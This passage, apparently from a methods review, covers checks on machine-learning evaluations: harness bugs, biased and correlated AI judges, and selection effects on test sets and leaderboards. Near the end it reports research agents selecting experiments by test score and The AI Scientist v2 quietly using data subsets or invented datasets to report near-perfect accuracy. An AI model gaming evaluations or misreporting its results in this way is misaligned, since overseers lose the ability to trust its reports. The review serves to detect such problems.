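In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards had raised the MATH-500 score from 49.4% to 70.8%, but the untrained model scored 64.3% in the standardised evaluation. The real gain is 6.5 points if a better set-up would help only the untrained model, but still 21.4 if it would add 15 points to both models. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not rerun the trained models, so they cannot tell which is true. Their review does show that the papers' own evidence was too weak to establish how much the training had helped. They asked researchers to release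 trained models and individual answers, which would let others settle such questions.

In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues reported that their results held across several prompts, which counts against the idea that one bad prompt produced the whole effect. They also found an irrelevant prompt that raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. This supports the critics, because the gain was nearly as large as the one from random rewards and required no training.

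The standardised evaluation came from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They tested nine models repeatedly while changing one setting at a time. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, changing only the random seed or only the temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points. Scores also fell when a length limit cut off the working, or when prompts left out the chat format a model had been trained on.

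They also found that one model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters, even after averaging over seeds. S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one harness and 17.7% with another under otherwise identical conditions, though a second model scored exactly the same with both.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 30 seeds on a test as small as AIME. This reduces the error from luck, but not the error from a setting that all the runs share. For instance, if every run has a length limit of 4,000 tokens, all 30 will penalise whichever method writes longer answers. A technique that only makes a model more concise will then appear to improve its mathematics.

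Repeated runs may also share more than researchers intend. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), one kind of training data beat another by 3.7 points, only somewhat more than the variation between machines. The method has a model generate solutions, then trains on the correct ones. All the seeds used the same set of generated solutions, so the spread between them left out the variation from generating the solutions and understated the uncertainty.

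Many published gains shrank when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the models under the same conditions. On AIME 2024, OpenRS3 fell from a reported 46.7% to 29.7%, and DeepScaleR from 43.1% to 37.0%. They found no statistically significant improvement from OpenRS over its base model, but DeepScaleR did improve significantly on many benchmarks.

### Harness bugs reported in 2026

Testing an agent requires more code than marking a written answer, and several reports in 2026 described errors in that code. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which researchers had set up partly to reduce bugs in agent evaluation. In one of its benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, an agent has to change flight bookings for a simulated customer, and the grader then compares the bookings database with the correct one.

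HAL ran nine models in two agent programs, a general-purpose one and one written for this benchmark. The general-purpose program scored 13 points lower on the tasks that involve the database. But the grader runs only if a conversation ends in a recognised way, and the general-purpose program often sent a closing message and stopped. The grader scored 51% of the general-purpose program's conversations and 98% of the other program's, and HAL recorded the unscored ones as failures. When Liu graded all the conversations, the general-purpose program's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

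Many tasks require no change to the database, so an agent that does nothing passes them, and most of the recovered passes were on such tasks. The comparison is now fair because the benchmark's rule treats both programs alike, but it is weaker evidence of ability than it appears. On tasks that do require a change, the general-purpose program rose only from 28% to 33%.

Liu also found that HAL's logs included steps the agent had not taken, which matters to anyone who audits by reading logs. The grader replays the reference solution to work out the correct database, and HAL had saved those steps as the agent's. This affected 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record contained the complete solution. HAL's maintainers confirmed this error, the missing grades and a third error that doubled some reported costs. They added warnings within five weeks, but the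 archived scores remain unchanged.

The same grading function caused a different error in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026). After replaying the reference solution, the function leaves the database in its solved state. This is harmless in the benchmark's own program, which reads the result once. Chen's harness scored each conversation again afterwards, so it was mostly checking the reference solution against itself. Of 4,320 conversations, 94.3% appeared successful, but the figure fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the agents' actual steps on a clean database. The correction lowered each agent's score by between 24 and 34 points and changed which one came first. Reviewing the function and the harness separately would probably have missed the problem, because neither was faulty on its own.

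Some bugs weaken only the baseline. *Faster and Better?* (2026) examines methods that make robot-control models run faster by skipping some computation. On one set of tasks, the original model succeeded 0.4% of the time and came last. After bugs in the benchmark were fixed, it succeeded 53.2% of the time and came first. When an established model scored near zero, someone should have watched the robot to find out why.

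*Position* (2026) describes how an error in a harness for agents doing machine-learning research made every agent look better. Two parts of the harness, written in different programming languages, interpreted a message differently, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. The automatic tests passed, and the output looked normal. The developers found the error only by going through the database.

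Auditors make such mistakes too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a check that altered the format of test questions to see whether scores would change. The code that wrote the prompts existed in two copies, and only one had been fixed. In the old copy, the alteration left the prompt unchanged for 0.2% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but in the copy that produced the scores, it left every prompt unchanged. An auditor looking only at the results would have seen stable scores and concluded that format didn't matter.

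### Which checks to do first

The first check is to run the baseline and compare its score with a published one. For a model scoring near 60% on 500 questions, chance makes the score vary between runs with a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, so a 15-point shortfall suggests a problem with the settings or the code. On AIME's 30 problems, a single run can differ from the published score by nearly 15 points by chance, so the comparison needs an average over many runs.

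The published score used to check a baseline should come from different software. Anyone who repeated LUFFY's baseline in the faulty version of OpenRLHF would probably have reproduced its low score and felt reassured. The published score should also be the best available for the same model and training data. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SRFT's baseline, they came within 1.4 points of the reported average, which most people would accept as a successful reproduction, but better settings added 5.5 points.

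If the baseline looks right, somebody should next read the exact text that the harness sent to the model, and then the raw outputs. For each method, they should take about 50 rejected answers and count how many the harness cut off, failed to parse or never graded. Suppose a method scores 50% and the parser wrongly rejects correct answers worth another 5 points. One in ten rejected answers is then correct, and a sample of 50 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A sample of accepted answers can reveal failures recorded as successes. With agents, the person checking also needs the model's original output, because a processed log may contain steps that the grader added.

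A few artificial runs help check the code. As with software tests, the reference solution should pass and a run that accomplishes nothing should fail. Chen adds that grading the same run twice, or grading the runs in another order, should not change any verdict. When Chen planted seven kinds of fault in graders, a set of eight such checks detected every kind and 54 of 57 variants. The checks did not transfer to a second benchmark because its software lacked the functions they needed.

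Comparing two implementations takes more work, so it comes last, and it is best to start with the easiest comparison. Passing stored answers through a second grader tests the parser without any new model runs. Running the model in a second harness also tests the prompts and settings. For training code, a single update on a whole batch can be compared with the update from the same batch split into four pieces, before retraining the baseline in another package. Implementations can agree and still be wrong, since OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early verl all had the same averaging bug.

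Regrading needs its own check. In one case Liu describes, a newer version of a benchmark's grader misread four files of saved conversations and rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and no error stopped the program. Before replacing any old scores, an auditor should list every verdict that changed and read a sample of them.

In an automated programme, it is worth doing these checks before the first agent starts. If someone later finds a training bug that affected only the baseline, rerunning the baseline a few times can still correct hundreds of comparisons.

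## Checking AI models used as judges

No answer key or set of tests can grade a research report or a piece of medical advice, so researchers often have a language model do it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe three ways of using a model as a judge. It can grade a single answer, for instance from 1 to 10. It can choose the better of two answers to the same question. Or it can check an answer against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that add up to a score.

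A judge's biases affect every experiment it grades, whatever the format. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. The judges chose the first answer 78% of the time, and reversing the order changed the winner in 55% of pairs. If a harness always puts the new method's answer first, a judge with this bias will report an improvement in experiment after experiment. Running both orders cancels this bias, but a preference for long or confident answers is harder to remove.

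### When a biased judge still ranks methods correctly

An AI judge can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. A method with true accuracy θ then scores 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) on average, which is too high if θ is below 75% and too low if it is above.

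If an AI judge, or any other grader, has the same error rates for every method, its errors shrink the gaps between the methods' scores but, on average, keep their order. For example, if a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a method that is right 70% of the time scores 72%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 66%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6 because each point of true accuracy adds only 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points to the score. Statisticians call this multiplier Youden's *J*. The order holds as long as *J* is above zero, though a small *J* can leave a gap too narrow to distinguish from chance.

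The judge can rank the methods wrongly if it is more lenient towards one of them. If it accepts 50% of B's wrong answers and 30% of A's, B scores 74% and overtakes A. Some extra leniency towards B would not change the ranking here, because B only draws level with A once the judge accepts 45% of B's wrong answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where a judge reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. *J* was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A second judge from another company, Gemma 4 31B, also scored Gemma 3 lower, by 11.5 points, so adding the second judge would only have increased confidence in the wrong ranking.

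### Mistakes that models share

Leniency is uneven partly because a judge has trouble spotting mistakes it would make itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. They left out the other questions because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right.

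On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong options would tempt any reader. That does not explain why models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more than others. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture.

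Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those related to it, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. An automated search for better methods could therefore stall near the judge's own accuracy, with real improvements recorded as failures.

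Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity on all questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone predicts:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, based on the probabilities they assign to each. Expected agreement is what that chance would be if the models were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.42. A similarity of zero means they agree no more often than independent models would.

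Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could reflect accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen scored lower than Llama on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes more similar to one another's, even when they came from different developers. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar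 to the judge without making it worse.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers, or those of its model family. Pombal and colleagues measured it using criteria that a program can check. In one experiment, judges predicted whether code would pass a set of tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with other models' code. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most of the twelve judges slightly favored their own answers, but the effect was statistically significant for only two. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

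Earlier studies may have overstated how much AI judges favour their own answers. A model's wrong answers are mostly on questions it finds hard, and on those it may be unable to recognise any model's mistakes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured when they repeated four earlier studies. Some judges still favoured themselves: on one set of general requests, Gemma-2-9B preferred its own inferior answer 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the control. The remaining self-preference matters most when comparing methods, because a judge that misses every method's mistakes equally often can still rank the methods correctly.

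Raw comparisons can also overstate self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own texts higher than other models' texts and Grok 4.3 scored its own lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared with controls in place.

Awuni and colleagues controlled for quality by having different judges compare the same answers. Each of the four judges compared answers from all four model families, but none judged its own answers. Simply comparing how each judge treated its own family and the others made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. When judges were compared on the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each picked their own family's answers 7.6 points more often than the other three judges did. The average across all four families was 6.7 points. Controlling for human judgments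 of quality barely changed the estimate, although the people often disagreed with one another.

A judge can also favour a model trained on answers from a model related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the copies. The leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate from the judge whose answers it was trained on exceeds its average win rate from the two judges involved. If a copy wins 62% of contests with that judge and 38% with the other, its average is 50% and the score is 24%.

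The leakage score was 23.6% for copies of Mistral-7B taught by GPT-4o and Gemini. It fell to 8.9% when closely related models did the judging and to 2.8% with more distant members of the same families. Leakage is not inevitable, since the score for GPT-4o and Llama was about zero. Style seems to account for part of the leakage. In a later test with a different set-up, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

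In automated research, these biases matter most when some of the methods being compared are more closely related to the judge than others. If fifty experiments prompt the same model in different ways, the judge's bias toward that model largely cancels out. But if one method trains on text from the judge's model family and the baseline does not, the judge may score that method higher for its style, and the agents will report the higher score as better reasoning.

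### Whether several judges help

Suppose five judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of questions, and the majority decides. If they err independently, three or more are wrong with probability 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or 5.8%. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single judge. If all five give the same verdict on a random half of the questions, still wrong 20% of the time, and err independently on the other half, the majority is wrong 12.9% of the time.

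| How the five judges err | Majority wrong | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Together on half the questions, independently on the rest | 12.9% | 15% |
| Only on a hard third of the questions, where each has a 60% chance of error | 22.8% | 4% |
| Always together | 20% | 20% |

The correlation between judges' errors doesn't by itself determine how well a panel will do. It is 0.5 in both middle rows, but in the third row the majority is wrong more often than a single judge. This happens because most judges are wrong on hard questions, and voting makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

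Real panels of AI judges are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of results, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second set, the majority was right on 77.7% of items and the best judge on 84.2%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, since people also disagreed about many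 of the items.

Newer models are more accurate judges, but their errors are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge. This can happen when errors concentrate on hard questions.

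Wrong reference labels may explain part of that high correlation. If 4% of the labels are wrong and three judges each err independently on 4% of the pairs, each judge appears 92% accurate and their apparent errors have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels hardly affected the correlation among ten weaker judges, but this was because those judges made so many errors of their own. Researchers should recheck the reference labels for pairs where the best models all disagree with them before concluding that those models share blind spots.

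Adding weaker judges to a panel of strong ones made the panel more independent, but a smaller panel of strong judges was more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% as a panel. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, panels reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

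An analyst who uses a panel should count each question as one observation, however many judges vote on it. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the ten weaker judges preferred one set of answers. Depending on the type of question, up to 28% of samples gave a significant result when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent but not when it treated each pair as one observation.

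### When one model family writes, grades and reviews

In a fully automated programme, models from one family may write a report, grade its results and review it. Suppose the grader and the reviewer would each miss 20% of serious mistakes. If they miss them independently, 4% get past both checks, but if they miss the same ones, 20% do and the review adds nothing. The share could even exceed 20%, because the mistakes left in the report are ones that the writer, a model from the same family, has already failed to notice.

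Pooling several reviews by the same model cannot catch faults that the model consistently overlooks. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that pools five reviews, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. On human-written papers, the reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 69%, compared with 66% for people. This comparison doesn't show how well the reviewer detects the faults typical of machine-written papers, such as invented results.

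Another automated reviewer did less well. In their study of 117 machine-written papers, Zhang and colleagues also had it score 200 human submissions to a leading conference. On a ten-point scale, it scored the accepted papers 0.25 points higher than the rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. The comparison is a little unfair to the automated reviewer, because the conference used the human scores to make its decisions.

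Testing a reviewer model is more useful than assuming that one from a different company will do. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and gave three leading models the same one-sentence prompt. GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. With more detailed instructions, Claude found 79% of the numerical errors by reading and 91% when it could also run code. Recalculating a number is a particularly good check because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the model's estimate of what is plausible. A team can also plant errors in its own agents' reports, though the agents' natural mistakes may be harder to find.

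### Validating a judge

Validation starts with human labels for a random sample of answers from each method in the comparison, including the baseline. The precautions for checking an answer key also apply here, and labellers should not see the judge's verdicts. At least two people should label each answer independently. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators agreed on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in human labels distort the judge's estimated error rates. This distortion can be corrected if the human error rates are known and the judge's errors are independent of the human ones. If people and the judge both overrate long answers, comparing their labels will not reveal the bias.

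The next step is to report, separately for each method, how often the judge accepted right answers and how often it accepted wrong ones. One can then correct each score:

estimated accuracy = (judge's score − share of wrong answers accepted) / *J*

In the earlier example, this gives (0.72 − 0.3)/0.6 = 70% for A and (0.74 − 0.5)/0.4 = 60% for B, which restores the right order. Using one average rate for both methods can be worse than no correction. If the analyst assumes that the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers from either method, the corrected scores are 64% for A and 68% for B, and B's false lead doubles from 2 points to 4. In Fiedler's biology comparison, correcting both models with shared rates widened the false deficit from 12.7 points to 33.

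Separate rates are not enough when the judge is very poor. In the same comparison, they gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the accuracy in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's score on all the answers and its score on that sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. PPI++ correctly found Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true 4.8. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when *J* is low or differs clearly between methods.

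Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty shows how many labels this takes. With the judge in the example, human labels on 100 right and 100 wrong answers leave A's accuracy uncertain by about 8 points either way, however many answers the judge grades. Without the judge, human labels on 200 randomly chosen answers would leave an uncertainty of about 6 points. With a judge that grades 95% of both right and wrong answers correctly, the same 100 and 100 labels would leave about 4. A mediocre judge can therefore give a less precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly, and none of these samples could confirm a gain of 2 points.

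A programme with hundreds of methods, too many to label a sample for each, can label samples from the baseline and the current best method, and repeat this whenever a new method takes the lead or the judge's model version changes. Each new leader needs its own sample because a search that keeps the highest score tends to select methods that the judge overrates.

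## Checking for selection against a single test set

A search that keeps the highest score selects for luck as well as quality, even when the dataset, grader and code have no errors. Suppose agents test 150 equally good methods, each of which would correctly answer 70% of an endless supply of similar questions. On a test of 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Most scores fall between 66% and 74%, but the highest is about 75.4% on average. Someone who sees only that score would think the method about 5.4 points better than it is.

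### How the false gain depends on the number of attempts

If *n* methods are equally good, the winner's score is too high by about

*m* × σ × √(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the standard error of one score and ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two methods. The multiplier *m* is the average highest value among *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the false gain in percentage points, assuming a true accuracy of 70% on 500 questions.

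| Equally good methods | *m* | False gain, independent scores | False gain, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.6 | 4.7 |

The false gain grows slowly with the number of attempts and shrinks as the test gets longer. Using 2,000 questions instead of 500 halves the false gain for any given number of attempts.

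Correlation between methods reduces the false gain because methods that succeed on the same questions have scores that rise and fall together, so none gains a lead. An auditor can estimate the correlation from stored answers. For two methods that are both 70% accurate, ρ = 1 − *d*/0.42, where *d* is the share of questions that only one of them gets right. Methods that differ on 21% of the questions have a correlation of 0.5. Rewordings of a single prompt might differ on only 5%, and the best score among 150 of them would be about 1.9 points too high.

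Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, because methods usually differ in quality, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as the method's accuracy. If the methods' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, about the same as the standard error of each score, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average method is real.

Rerunning the winner with a new random seed removes only the luck of that run. The 500 test questions may still happen to suit the method.

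In the AgentRxiv experiment, one laboratory's best score on MATH-500 rose by 8 points over 40 reports. If 40 methods were only as good as the baseline and their scores were independent, the best of them would still score about 4.4 points above it by chance. Chance could therefore account for a little over half of the rise, or less if the scores were correlated. But this calculation assumes that the laboratory chose all 40 methods in advance, which it did not.

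### When each experiment builds on the last winner

Building each attempt on the best earlier result can create larger false gains on a test set than making the same number of separate attempts. Suppose every change to a method alters the result on 20 of the 500 questions, each altered result is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and no change is a real improvement. If agents try fifty changes to the original method, the best will appear to gain about 2 points. If they instead try ten changes, keep the best, try ten changes to that version and continue for five rounds, each round will appear to add about 1.4 points, for a total of nearly 7. On new questions, neither winner would do better than the original.

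Two remedies from 2015 limit how much information about the test data leaks into the search. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, in which a server compares a method's result on the training data with its result on the test data. If the two are close, the server returns the training result, which reveals very little about the test questions. If they differ, the method has probably overfitted, and the server returns the test result with random noise added. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It releases a new score only when a submission beats the best so far, and it rounds that score.

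Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a version of the Ladder that tells an agent only whether it has set a new record. Because the feedback is so limited, one can count all the models to which it could have led. With *N* possible models and *n* test questions, the test score and true accuracy differ by no more than

√[ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*)]

except with probability δ. In their set-up, an agent makes up to 50 submissions and stops after seven records. By the seventh, about 14 million sequences of answers are possible, but only the logarithm of that number enters the formula. With 5,000 questions, the margin is 2.4 points at the first record and 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence for all seven together. With 500 questions, the last margin would be 14.9 points, far too wide to confirm an 8-point gain. The formula covers the worst case, and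 actual errors are usually much smaller.

### Why reused benchmarks have often remained useful

Human researchers have reused benchmarks for years with less damage than the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues summarise the two main studies, both from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used image collections, using the original procedures. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over. Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform where entrants see public scores while they compete and a separate set of scores decides the winner. They compared the public and final rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

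One explanation is that competing models make similar predictions, so their scores are highly correlated and picking the best one overfits the test set less. Another, proposed by Bertran and colleagues, is that good methods usually combine familiar choices, so their descriptions are too short to encode the peculiarities of thousands of test examples.

They tested this with agents running on Claude Opus. One agent searched for a good model on each of eight tasks, seeing only validation scores, which are measured on the data used to choose between models. Another agent summarized the method in at most 32 tokens. A third, which had the training data but not the validation data or the first agent's code, tried to rebuild the model from that summary. For 38 of 41 record-setting models, the rebuilt version scored within 5% of the original or beat it. Scores on separate test data closely followed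 the validation scores on all eight tasks, so ordinary searching had caused no visible overfitting.

The result changed when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score by any means. Of 102 models, 38 then scored more than 10% better on the validation set than on separate data. Rebuilding each model from a short description exposed all 38, because the rebuilt models lost this advantage, but it also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. The researchers had made overfitting easier on several tasks by using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels, so the test may be less accurate on milder cases.

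This is good evidence that agents do not automatically ruin a large test set by reusing it, but it is less reassuring for a test of 500 questions. The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. On a test of that size, at 70% accuracy, the highest score among 150 equally good methods would be only 1.7 points too high. The separate data also came from the same source as the validation data and had the same kind of labels, so the experiment could not reveal a flaw shared by both. A method that exploits such a flaw can have a very short description. In the invented mathematics example, "give decimals" would have been enough to gain eight points from the faulty key.

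Agents have shown larger gaps in data-science competitions. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing an agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That probably overstates the loss from relying on validation scores, because choosing by test score also favours entries that were lucky on the test. The paper's own system fixes the data splits in advance, hides the labels, and uses one part of the data to guide the search and another to choose the final entry. Its average percentile kept improving between 24 and 72 hours, from 81.5 to 83.1.

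They conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier "overfitting", and that agents had not memorised the validation data. Some of the noise came from changing the data splits between attempts, which let weak methods win on a favourable split. Knowing the cause matters for repairing a system, but choosing the highest of many noisy scores creates a false gain whether or not agents memorised the data.

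### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

A reader can allow for selection only if the number of attempts is public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models and the votes determine each model's rating. Some companies tested several private versions of a model and published the rating of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions there in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

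*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much ratings vary by chance by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model on LMArena's leaderboard. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can gain from noise by publishing only its best result.

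The dispute over the size of the gain is harder to settle. The paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high. The gain therefore depends heavily on how many votes each version had received when the company chose between them.

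LMArena also notes that the bias shrinks as new votes arrive. If a rating combines 3,000 votes from before a version was chosen with 3,000 from afterwards, an 11-point bias falls to about 5.5. Leaving out the earlier votes would remove the bias at once. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several private versions, but a rating stays preliminary until the released model has received enough new votes.

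Collecting new votes corrects for luck in a model's score, but not for the model's fit to the tastes of one group of voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts similar to the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

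Singh and colleagues also say that only some companies knew they could test privately, while LMArena says the option was open to everyone under a policy published in March 2024. Equal access would make the competition fairer, but each published rating would still be the best of an unknown number of ratings.

### Research agents that choose by test score

Some research agents select on the test set without being told to. Luo and colleagues studied how two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, decide which of several experiments to pursue or report. They collected 20 projects, each with five experiments that training, validation and test scores ranked in the same order. They reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment on training and validation data had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices after the reversal.

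| | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Chose the worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 choices. The AI Scientist v2 followed the test scores more closely, but both systems used them, so the test scores they report are partly a result of selection. A developer could prevent this by keeping test scores out of the information the system uses to choose.

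The problem is seldom visible in the finished paper. From the text alone, the AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested caught 32% of the papers affected by selection on test scores. With logs and code, it caught 67%. It wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound papers in both cases. If 20 papers in 100 had the fault, the auditor with logs and code would flag about 35, of which only 13 would have it. The auditor could help a person decide which logs to read first, but the person would still need to read them.

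Another experiment in the study provides a simple check. The researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no legitimate method should score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported test accuracies between 97% and 100%. In those runs it had used a subset of the supplied data or made up its own dataset, and the papers did not always disclose this.

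### Nine agents improving one score

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study that shows how effective this kind of search can be and how hard its best score is to interpret. Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from labels supplied by a weaker one. This problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model was a version of Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong one had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer.

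The agents tried to raise the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy of the new model − accuracy of the weak teacher) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak teacher)

A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. Each agent began with a different research direction. Without that variety, they settled on a few ideas, such as having the model learn from its own predictions, and made slower progress.

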